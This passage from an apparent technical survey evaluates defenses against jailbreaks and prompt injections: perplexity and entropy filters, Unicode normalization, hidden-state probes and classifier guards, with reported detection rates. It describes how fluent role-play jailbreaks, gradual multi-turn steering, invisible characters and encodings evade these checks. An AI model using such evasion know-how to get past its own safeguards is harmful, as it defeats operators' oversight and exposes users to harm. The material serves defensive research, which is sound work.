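Alshaalan and Rodrigues proposed a running total in place of a fixed window. At each token they measured the model's entropy, meaning how uncertain it was about what would come next. They compared this with the typical level in the developer's own fixed instructions, which gives a standardized value Z for each token, and updated a total W:

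W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t).

A single spike of 5 soon fades because later below-average tokens pull the running total back toward zero. Fifty tokens, each one unit above normal, raise the total to 50, past the alarm level of about 44 that Alshaalan and Rodrigues used for one model. The method suits fluent suffixes because they tend to raise the model's uncertainty slightly over many tokens.

The entropy detector's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.91, better than the best window on four models, equal on one and worse on one. On Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. Half the test prompts were attacks, so its scores imply that it also flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, but a product could not block that many. Most of the improvement came from adding up evidence over time. A running total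 of token surprise, the quantity behind perplexity, did even better than entropy on Llama 2 7B.

Results for injected emails show a similar difference between gibberish and readable text. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini*, Google DeepMind's researchers measured the perplexity of only the retrieved email, the part an attacker controls.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on Gemini 1.5 models, a perplexity filter caught between 68% and 90% of injections containing gibberish, with at most 1% false positives. The filter did poorly on injections that a person could read. On the newer Gemini 2.0 with the filter in place, even attacks that weren't designed to evade it succeeded between 65% and nearly 100% of the time.

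### An audit with predictions fixed in advance

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested perplexity filtering and five other defenses only on fluent jailbreaks. Before inspecting the results, they wrote down the assumption each defense relies on and the pattern that should appear if fluent jailbreaks violate that assumption. The attacks were 100 prompts, drawn from more than 40 public sources, that used devices such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The targets were six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

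The perplexity filter was predicted to detect almost nothing at any threshold, and it flagged 0 of 3,000 records, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks. The records are 600 prompt-model pairs, each counted at five thresholds, so the successes amount to about 69 per threshold rather than 346 different prompts.

This agrees with Alon and Kamfonas's finding that their classifier missed the 23 handwritten jailbreaks, but it is hard to tell what the audit's filter measured. Pratap and colleagues describe it as a token-ratio detector with thresholds from 2 to 10, which make more sense as multiples of some baseline than as raw perplexities. They name no reference model and give no perplexities for harmless text, so they show no evidence for their claim that the attacks scored at or below the harmless range. They also say that a token-ratio heuristic filtered another 803 records without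 any score above the threshold, but do not say whether it blocked those prompts.

The other single-prompt defenses in the audit change the prompt and check the result. SmoothLLM makes ten copies, swaps random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. This works against optimized suffixes because a few wrong characters usually break them, but typos don't change the meaning of a role-play scenario. Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the attack is a harmful request followed by a suffix, one of the deletions exposes the bare request. Self-Denoised Smoothing masks some of the words and asks the model to fill them in, while Semantic Smoothing rewrites the prompt without changing its meaning.

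| Defense | Average attack success, six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |

None of these defenses helped consistently. Attack success against Erase-and-Check was 13.16% whether it erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as expected if the harmful content has no particular location. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense, since the four models missing from the table refused all 100 prompts without any defense.

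Pratap and colleagues emphasize that Phi-4's figure rose from 24% to 38% when SmoothLLM protected it, and conclude that a defense can make a model less safe. The perplexity test is a reason for caution, because a filter that never flags anything can't change a model's answers, yet Phi-4's figure fell from 24% to 11%. Either the unexplained heuristic blocked some prompts, or the measurements vary by that much from run to run. The SmoothLLM result is statistically significant by itself (p ≈ 0.03), but it is the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

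Another test covered a monitor that reads a conversation after every turn, against attacks that spread a harmful goal over four polite messages. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of those and in 15.1% of the rest, so an alarm was slightly less likely when the attack succeeded. Each message looked harmless, and the monitor usually did not accumulate enough evidence to raise an alarm before the jailbreak.

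The monitor's designers reported a 93% success rate on their own test set, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The designers did not specify how to combine evidence across turns, so Pratap and colleagues used their own rule, a running total like the one Alshaalan and Rodrigues apply to tokens. They also pooled results from a keyword scorer and a language model scorer, which could hide a large difference between the two. Their 15.1% false positive rate covers every conversation that did not end in a jailbreak. If some of those were failed attacks, flagging them was correct, and the rate on harmless conversations could be quite different.

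One hundred prompts is a small sample, and two models account for nearly all the single-prompt jailbreaks. An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labeled which attacks succeeded, and people checked only some of its labels. These limits make the smaller differences between defenses unreliable. They matter less for the perplexity result, because mistakes by the judge could not have caused the filter's zero detections. The filter also failed even though the attackers did not try to adapt, which made the test easier.

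### Encoded text, invisible characters and look-alike letters

Some attacks disguise the characters of a text in ways the model can still understand. Damianakis and Psounis group altered spellings, invisible characters, standard encodings and poorly covered languages together, because each exploits a gap between what a defense inspects and what the model can read. Text in a different language is still ordinary text, but the other disguises leave a trace in the characters. Normalization, which converts text to a standard form before it reaches a detector, can often remove that trace.

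Perplexity is an unreliable way to find invisible characters. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested a detector that labels unusually predictable text as AI-written. Shill and Nandi set it to flag about 1% of human documents, then inserted invisible zero-width characters into the documents. The detector flagged 98.5% of the altered documents. The insertions had made the text more predictable to the detector's reference model, probably because the same characters kept recurring. A perplexity filter for jailbreaks, which looks for unpredictable text, could therefore pass such documents. Stripping the invisible characters restored 97% of the documents exactly and brought the false flags back to 1.0%.

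NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure, converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, but it does not convert look-alike letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word. Shill and Nandi added a table of 47 look-alike pairs, and on one of their two collections detection returned to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. Unicode's own, much longer list replaced 98% of the substituted letters, compared with 62% for their table, but it raised false flags on unaltered human writing for four of the nine detectors. No cleanup restored documents in which Shill and Nandi had replaced words with synonyms, because the new words are as ordinary as the old ones.

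Normalization also reduces real injections, but only the kind it targets. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) planted instructions in web pages that a model retrieved to answer questions. Normalization cut the success rate of injections using zero-width characters from 23.2% to 7.8% and added less than 0.5% to the response time. It made almost no difference to instructions in hidden parts of a page's HTML (34.0% against 33.1%). A tool that strips hidden HTML reduced the success rate of those to 12.3% but had no effect on injections using zero-width characters. Guo and Wei also found that normalization can miss look-alike characters inside blocks of code.

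How often models follow invisible instructions depends on their tools and prompts. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in trivia questions and tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without tools or a hint about the hidden text, the models followed it at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code, but still no hint, they followed it between 0% and 11% of the time. With both the tool and decoding instructions, some models followed it nearly 100% of the time, but an attacker who controls only a web page usually couldn't put such instructions in the developer's prompt. Graves recommends removing specific groups of invisible characters, because removing them all would damage some Indian scripts and emoji.

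A scanner needs a decoder to catch attacks hidden in encodings such as Base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, describes an input scanner that caught zero-width characters, look-alikes and full-width letters on its own. It missed instructions in Base64 or in the encoding used for web addresses because it had no decoding step. For text with several layers of encoding, a scanner would have to decode and rescan repeatedly until the text stopped changing. This works for encodings the defender thought to include, but a more capable model may understand others. Ball and colleagues' theorem relies on a larger gap of this kind between what the filter and the model can decode.

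Normalization can also serve as a detector. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the normalized version, raising an alert when control or formatting characters have disappeared, and logging what changed. A system that cleans the text and discards the original loses the evidence that someone tried to hide something. The alert needs some tolerance, since a family emoji or a sentence in Hindi can contain invisible characters for good reasons.

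### Harmless text that scores high

People often write harmless text that has high perplexity under the reference model. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, in which "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137, but doubling the last letter raises it to about 1,045. That single typo is enough to put the sentence above the threshold of 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas tested.

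Short texts are especially prone to high perplexity scores because they have few other tokens to offset an unusual one. Among the ordinary prompts that Alon and Kamfonas scored, the highest values came from single words and short phrases, particularly those with non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Some one-word replies, such as "continue", produced no valid score. These replies make sense in a conversation, but the filter processed them without the preceding messages.

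Code and rare languages can cause false alarms even in longer texts. The Gemini researchers warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so no single threshold or window length may suit every topic. Text in a language that was rare in the reference model's training data also scores high, so speakers of that language would face more false alarms. A newer multilingual reference model should narrow this gap, though a low overall false positive rate can still hide a high rate for a small group of users. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking the rate separately for different languages and subjects, and recalibrating as traffic changes.

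Developers can still use a score like this, which takes little compute, to choose which prompts get a slower check. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were suffix attacks, Alshaalan and Rodrigues sent only prompts with a high running total to the guard model Llama Guard. This cut calls to the guard by 34% to 42%, depending on its version, with about the same overall accuracy as sending every prompt to the guard. But all the attacks in that stream had optimized suffixes. A fluent jailbreak written by a person might never raise the total enough to reach the guard, even if the guard would have recognized it.

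## Detectors built on embeddings and hidden states

Detectors built on embeddings or hidden states represent each text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, while a perplexity filter uses only one. They can therefore pick up differences in meaning, or in how the model processes the text, even when fluent wording hides them. They separate attacks from harmless prompts well on many test sets, but it is often unclear which difference they are using.

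### From text to vector

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, and the updated vector is called a hidden state. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model from Microsoft, has 32 layers and 3,072 numbers in each hidden state, so it computes 98,304 numbers for every token.

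Most detectors keep only the hidden states of the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole prompt. When Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) averaged over all tokens instead in *SALLIE*, their detector flagged more than 80% of harmless text inputs on both models they tried.

A sentence embedding is a single vector that a separate model computes for a whole text, so anyone who has the text can get one. Only whoever runs the target model can read its hidden states, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't use them.

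### Measuring distance from normal

Nearest-neighbor scoring compares the vector of a new text with a stored collection of vectors from harmless texts. The score is the distance to the closest stored vector, or to the k-th closest, and a large distance means the collection contains nothing similar.

Mahalanobis distance replaces the collection with two summaries, the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the harmless vectors vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector that follows hidden states while a model writes its answer, uses the standard formula for a vector h:

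d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions that vary independently, with variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. A point two units from the mean scores √(2²/4) = 1 if it lies along the first axis and √(2²/0.25) = 4 if it lies along the second. The scores differ, even though the ordinary distance is the same, because harmless texts often lie that far from the mean along the first axis but almost never along the second.

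The correction improves detection on real text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Ordinary distance from the safe mean separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance with an AUC of 0.944.

Mahalanobis distance requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has 524,800 distinct entries for vectors of 1,024 numbers, so designers often compress the vectors first. It can also miss anomalies because it measures distance from a single mean. Suppose harmless texts form two tight clusters at −5 and +5 on one axis. The mean is then 0 and the variance about 25, so the harmless texts score about 1, while a text at 0, where no harmless text lies, scores 0. Nearest-neighbor scoring would flag the text at 0 because its closest neighbor is about five units away.

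Unlike these two methods, a probe needs examples of attacks. A common kind computes σ(w·h + b) from the hidden state h, where σ converts the result into a probability. The weights w and the constant b are learned from texts labeled as attacks or harmless. The probe measures position only along the direction that best separated its training examples. It is therefore more sensitive than a general distance measure to attacks like those it was trained on, but it cannot detect an attack that is unusual only in other directions.

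Nearest-neighbor detectors can also use labeled examples. SALLIE, a detector from Azov and colleagues, finds the k closest examples in a mixed collection of attacks and harmless inputs, calculates the share that are attacks, and averages that share over a range of layers. For text inputs to Phi-3.5, it used five neighbors, 16 layers and a threshold of 0.65. A prompt with three attacks among its five neighbors at every layer would score 0.6 and pass.

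### Sentence embeddings and topic

Sentence embeddings mostly encode what a text is about, so detectors that use them work better on attacks with unusual subjects than on attacks with ordinary ones. Ganguly and colleagues built a detector, T3, from about 40,000 harmless prompts and no attacks. It uses three embedding models and checks, among other things, whether a new text falls inside the neighborhoods of known harmless ones. The better of its two versions reached an AUC between 0.96 and 0.99 on six collections of toxic or hateful text. On XSTest, a collection of short prompts designed to show whether a system confuses harmless requests with harmful ones, the two versions reached only 0.58 and 0.68.

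Some of T3's best results may reflect differences in topic more than differences in harm. It reached an AUC above 0.99 on policy violations involving code and human resources, but Ganguly and colleagues drew the harmless examples for each comparison from general-purpose English prompts. A detector that flagged every text about programming would also have done well. The same problem affects their finding that a system trained only on English works almost equally well in more than 14 languages, because the results don't measure how often it would flag a harmless question in German.

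The scoring rule can matter as much as the embedding. On AdvBench's plain harmful requests, T3 had an AUC of about 0.96. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant that subtracts the distance to a broader background distribution, had an AUC of 0.36 on the same requests, so it usually ranked them as more normal than harmless prompts. A harmful request in plain English needs no unusual language, so Ganguly and colleagues' argument that attacks must depart from typical language to work is true of only some attacks.

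Hidden states can also encode topic, particularly in early layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested probes at two depths of one model. The early-layer probe was better at separating two collections of harmless prompts (AUC 0.866) than at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643). The middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. An attack designed to evade it succeeded every time.

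### What hidden states reveal about jailbreaks

Hidden states can be useful for anomaly detection because they reflect how the model has partly interpreted the text. A role-play prompt that a perplexity filter would pass may still produce unusual hidden states.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* looked for such states in eight models. Its detector stacks the hidden states of many prompts into a three-way array (prompt, token position, vector entry), compresses the array to 20 numbers per prompt, and trains a classifier on those numbers at each layer. The classifier easily separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in every model, often from the early layers. Three of the models had no instruction or safety training, and a fourth had been deliberately modified to remove its safety behavior, so the classifier probably does not depend on a model's ability to recognize requests it should refuse.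 The jailbreaks were mostly invented personas and commands to ignore the rules, and their distinctive form may have been enough to separate them from harmless prompts.

The study also used the classifier to intervene on the modified model, skipping any layer where the estimated probability of a jailbreak exceeded 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. However, the study counted garbled answers to jailbreaks as successes for the intervention, and it doesn't report how many of the jailbreaks worked without it. The test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training ones, and none used an optimized suffix.

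Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a signal that would need almost no training. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to get an early guess at the next token. They then tracked the entropy, or uncertainty, of that guess from token to token through each prompt.

Average entropy was an inconsistent signal, but the trend in entropy was more useful. On Llama and Qwen models, entropy fell at a larger share of steps in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, while on a Gemma model it rose at a larger share. About two thirds of the way through the layers, the share of steps in the expected direction had a mean AUC of 0.941 on Llama and Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma. A related measure, the rank correlation between entropy and position, had an AUC of 0.796 on Gemma at that depth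 but 0.458 at the last layer, which is no better than chance.

The harmful prompts in this study were bare requests from standard collections, not disguised jailbreaks. Nikolenko and colleagues also ran a harder test, replacing the ordinary harmless prompts with ones written to resemble harmful requests. The mean AUC fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. These values are below chance, so the harmless look-alikes usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues concluded that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. They have not yet compared it with simpler explanations such as length or topic.

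### SALLIE's results at a fixed threshold

Azov and colleagues trained SALLIE on about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, which included text and images with instructions written in them. Before the final test, they used separate validation data to choose the thresholds that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless inputs. The final test had about 1,000 harmless inputs and 1,550 attacks.

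| | SmolVLM2 | Gemma-3 | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text jailbreaks missed | 30% | 20% | 39% |
| Text injections missed | 76% | 25% | 32% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 0.2% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Image jailbreaks missed | 100% | 24% | 0% |
| Image injections missed | 59% | 32% | 0% |
| Harmless images flagged | 0% | 0% | 11% |

The method's performance depended heavily on which model's hidden states it used. The Gemma-3 detector caught 99% of the image injections from one source but none of the 140 from another, all of which the Phi-3.5 detector caught. Two false positive rates were far above the 0.1% target, at 6% for text on Gemma-3 and 11% for images on Phi-3.5. More tuning did not always help. For images on Phi-3.5, a version that shared its settings across models and adjusted only the threshold raised no false alarms and did slightly better overall.

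Azov and colleagues also prompted GPT-4.1 Mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to judge the same inputs. On text, it raised no false alarms and missed 7% of jailbreaks and 1% of injections, but it missed more of the image attacks than SALLIE did on Phi-3.5. SALLIE's main advantage is that it needs only one pass through a model and doesn't have to write out a verdict.

### Separating a request from its framing

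If harmful requests are hard to tell from harmless ones on similar subjects, a detector could look at how someone asks. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tried to split a hidden state into one vector for a prompt's goal and another for its framing, such as a film script or a plea from a friend. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of prompts that kept a goal and changed the framing, or the reverse. They then trained a small network to produce similar goal vectors for prompts with the same goal, and similar framing vectors for prompts with the same framing.

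The FrameShield detector scores only the framing vector. It first rescales the vector so that every direction has equal variance among about 1,200 harmless prompts, as Mahalanobis distance does. It then discards the directions that account for 80% of the original variance, because an unusual framing shows up in directions where harmless framings hardly vary, and sums the squares of the remaining components. The threshold is the 95th percentile, so about 5% of similar harmless prompts should exceed it.

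On eight models, the version that picks the most informative layer classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier hidden-state detector. Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, so it does not show how many attacks the detector would catch at a strict false positive rate. The test prompts came from the same artificial collection that Farzam and colleagues built to train the system. The scoring step uses only harmless prompts, but the network was trained on both harmless and harmful ones, and choosing the layer also required some harmful prompts.

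Goal and framing were also poorly separated. On Llama 3 8B, framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and the goal explained 18%. FrameShield may therefore still react to subject matter, which would make it less likely to work on new goals.

### Overlap with harmless prompts

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for seven families of jailbreak and several sets of harmless prompts. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest. If the full hidden-state space has the same layout, a single boundary around normal prompts would either miss some families or flag many harmless requests.

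The plots are qualitative, however. They compress thousands of dimensions into three, which can make separate groups appear to overlap, so they don't rule out a good detector. Dang and colleagues say the plots alone cannot settle whether the families share a common direction in the full space. The plots are still a reason to doubt that all jailbreaks form one cluster, since that claim often comes from similar plots of a single collection.

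The study's AUC figures depend heavily on what the harmful requests are compared with. To choose which layer to monitor, Dang and colleagues measured how well the spread of the model's attention separated harmful requests from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best layers came close to an AUC of 1, but almost any measure that responds to arithmetic could do the same.

### Presence of an injection or its success

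A hidden-state detector for prompt injection might track whether the model registers that a web page contains an instruction, or whether the model goes on to follow it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* tested five methods on both. It used a Qwen and a Gemma model with 26 to 35 billion parameters, 2,000 injections for each, and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. It sorted the injections by whether the model had visibly complied, then computed the AUC for each group against the same harmless inputs.

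| Method | What it measures | Qwen: successful / failed | Gemma: successful / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether the last token's hidden state resembles those of injected prompts | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts the model could put into words | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
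| Role Confusion | Whether outside text is represented like a developer's instruction | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the model has just read an injection | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting failed injections than successful ones, probably because blatant injections produce a stronger internal signal and are also easier for the model to reject than subtle ones. On Qwen, PIShield would look like a good detector if most of the test attacks failed and a poor one if most succeeded. The other three methods did better on successful attacks, most clearly Attention Tracker, which measures something close to whether the model is following the injected text.

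Part of this contrast could come from the choice of attacks. To get enough successes, the authors replaced some failed injections with strengthened versions that worked. These accounted for 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma and shared some added wording, which a detector could have detected. But they accounted for only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen, where all five methods showed the same tendency, so the wording probably isn't the main explanation. The authors also had to adapt several methods to a common format, and they tested only two models.

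They also cite BASIS, a study of six models, which supports the distinction. Its probe for whether an injection was present had an AUC of 1.000, but the probe's score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUC of only 0.707. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953. The first probe is more useful to an operator who wants to remove hostile text, and the second to one who wants to interrupt an agent only when the text is taking effect.

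### What a high score on a fixed test set can show

A high score on a fixed test set shows that the detector's vectors capture some difference between the set's attacks and harmless texts, but not which one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) suspected a problem because probes on hidden states did poorly on unfamiliar data. In *False Sense of Security*, they found that simple counts of short word sequences performed about as well as the probes, which had learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found similar shortcuts in agents, based on the position, length and formatting of the injected text. A fair test therefore needs harmless examples that match the attacks in everything except what makes them attacks.

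A detector can also have a high AUC and still catch too few attacks to be useful. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four hidden-state or gradient detectors on four models against twelve families of published jailbreaks, setting thresholds on real users' prompts. MTK, the detector from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tracks how the ranks of a prompt's nearest harmless neighbors, relative to malicious examples, change from layer to layer. On Llama 3 it had the highest mean AUC in the study.

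| Detector on Llama 3 | Mean AUC | Attacks caught, 1% false positive target | Attacks caught, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe (gradients) | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| HiddenDetect (refusal signals) | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |

The probe's 41.6% was the highest average detection rate on any model at the 1% false positive target. At that target, MTK caught barely more than windowed perplexity, whose AUC was not far above chance. Small changes in the threshold could also greatly change the results. For one family of suffix attacks on Llama 2, MTK's detection rate jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false positive rate using a tidy set of written instructions instead of real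 traffic, the actual rate on real users' prompts was 11.6% to 27.2%.

MTK's detection rate also depends on which examples it stores. On Llama 3, it caught 0.2% of those suffix attacks at the 5% target. Replacing 200 of its 800 malicious examples with similar attacks raised that to 100% but lowered detection of the other families by a few points. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the suffix attacks and cut average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

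The suffix itself seems to have kept MTK from detecting these requests on Llama 3. In a larger set of 850 different requests, MTK caught 0.7% with the suffix attached and 96.9% without it. Windowed perplexity caught every suffix attack in the original set on three of the four models, even at the 1% target. At that target, no hidden-state or gradient detector caught more than 10% of them on any model.

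## Classifier guards and how they judge an input

A classifier guard needs only the text, unlike detectors that read hidden states, so a developer can put one in front of any chatbot. Guards come in two main designs. Small encoders return a score in a fraction of a second and mostly recognize the wording of known attacks. Larger language models take longer, often seconds, but can assess what a request is for. Neither design can determine from a sentence alone who wrote it or whether the user wanted it carried out.

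### Small encoders trained on labeled prompts

An encoder is a language model that turns a text into a vector instead of writing a reply. Developers make a guard by further training an already trained encoder on prompts labeled harmless or malicious. A final layer converts the vector into a score between 0 and 1. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and a 2024 detector from the security company Protect AI both build on DeBERTa, an encoder from Microsoft. In the documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001, and an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions, followed by an unsafe request, scores 1.000.

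Meta's model card for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes the training data as a mix of web text, ordinary prompts and public collections of jailbreaks and injections. Meta added injections it had generated and attacks that testers had used on earlier versions. A text counts as "malicious" only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. A plain request for dangerous advice doesn't qualify, so Meta recommends using Prompt Guard alongside guards that look for harmful content.

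Meta also changed the model's training to penalize very negative energy on harmless examples. Energy is computed from the raw scores, say a and b, that a two-label classifier gives its labels before producing a probability. The standard definition is −log(eᵃ + eᵇ), which becomes very negative when either score is large. The penalty stops the model from becoming overconfident about the particular harmless texts it has seen. Meta credits this change for most of the improvement in detection at a strict threshold.

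| Guard | AUC, English | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | AUC, several languages | Delay for 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19 ms |

The larger model's AUC rose by only 0.011 between versions, but its detection rate more than quadrupled. These are Meta's own results on a private test set, which it built from different datasets than the training data.

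Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel, but each added segment is another chance for a false alarm. A web page of 5,000 tokens fills ten segments. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the page would have a 9.6% chance of at least one.

### Language models that give a verdict

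The other design uses a language model that writes its verdict. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned for this job. Its prompt contains a list of harm categories and the text to check, and it answers "safe" or "unsafe", naming the category if the text is unsafe. The probability it gives to the word "unsafe" can serve as a score. A developer can change the policy by editing the list, whereas changing what an encoder looks for requires retraining it.

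An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that gets the same job through its prompt, with no special training. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, describe one that checks messages to the Singapore government's public chatbots. It works through a fixed form:

1. Set aside any fictional, academic or code-based framing and identify the core request.
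2. Put the request in a category, such as an ordinary work instruction, general factual background, detailed harmful methods or an attempt to bypass safety rules.
3. Estimate the potential harm and look for signs of a defensive purpose, such as a question about how to recognize phishing emails.
4. Argue against the draft verdict.
5. Give a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence.

The system converts the last answer into a score from 0.0 for "safe, high confidence" to 1.0 for "attack, high confidence", and flags anything above 0.5. Because only six scores are possible, a developer can make the judge stricter or more lenient in a few large steps, but can't tune it to flag exactly 1% of harmless traffic, which an encoder's continuous score allows.

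The form seems to help. With every model that Le and colleagues tried, it produced a higher F1 (a score that weighs precision and detection rate equally) than a published OpenAI prompt for a direct verdict. Adding the models' internal reasoning to the form lowered F1 every time. Combining judges helped little. The best single judge scored 0.880 and the best group of three scored 0.901, while every group of four scored lower than the best three of its members did together.

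### Why guards catch fluent attacks

Perplexity filters miss fluent jailbreaks, but a guard trained on enough labeled examples can learn the features that often appear in them, such as invented personas and claims of special permission. A larger model may also recognize a request's purpose even when the wording is unfamiliar.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared several guards with a perplexity filter in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*. Two of the guards, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, are larger language models. WildGuard is an open moderation model, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Every detector received the same prompts for the attacks below.

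| Attacks caught | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard 1 | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks found online | 0% | 100% | 44% | 97% | 99% |
| Optimized suffixes | 38% | 92% | 61% | 98% | 100% |
| Readable machine-written jailbreaks | 0% | 58% | 52% | 98% | 99% |
| Requests broken into parts within a prompt | 0% | 6% | 16% | 50% | 64% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 0% | 0% | 5% | 20% | 65% |
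| Conversations that approach harm gradually | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 24% | 26% |

Prompt Guard 1, which relies on wording alone, caught all 1,000 human-written jailbreaks but almost none of the attacks in the last three rows. The jailbreaks came from a public collection and may have closely resembled its training data. GuardReasoner did much better on two of those three rows, which suggests it was responding partly to a request's purpose. The perplexity filter's result on suffixes is far below the near-perfect detection that Jain and colleagues reported. Its threshold was the highest perplexity among a set of plain harmful requests, so a single odd request could have made the filter very lenient.

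All the guards struggled with conversations that steer the model gradually toward harmful content. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is because many guards learn categories of harmful content, and the early messages of such a conversation contain none. The attack works through the steering, which harm labels capture poorly.

Catching an attack matters less when the model would have refused anyway. Across all nine attacks in the study by Wang, Ji and colleagues, Llama Guard caught about 30% of attempts, but the average attack success rate against Llama 3 8B fell only from 23.7% to 22.7%. GuardReasoner lowered it to 13.5%, but used the most memory and had one of the longest delays. Most of the other guards added less than half a second of delay. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of harmless prompts that sound toxic, but fewer than 5% when it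 could also read the model's answer.

### Accuracy and delay on the same messages

Le and colleagues compared encoders, specialized guards and LLM judges on 770 harmless messages from Singapore's public chatbots and 159 attacks that GPT-4o wrote and refined. They published precision and detection rate, and the false positive rates below are calculated from those figures.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Delay |
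|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.04 s |
| Protect AI | 39.6% | 17.3% | 0.04 s |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 54.1% | 9.6% | 1.00 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 73.6% | 1.9% | 0.53 s |
| Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 86.8% | 3.9% | 1.52 s |
| Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 4.8% | 2.02 s |
| Judge: GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 0.4% | 4.04 s |

Prompt Guard and the Gemini 3 Flash judge each raised 37 false alarms, but the judge caught 146 attacks and Prompt Guard caught 25. The judge also took about 50 times as long, although this is only a rough comparison because the two ran on different hardware.

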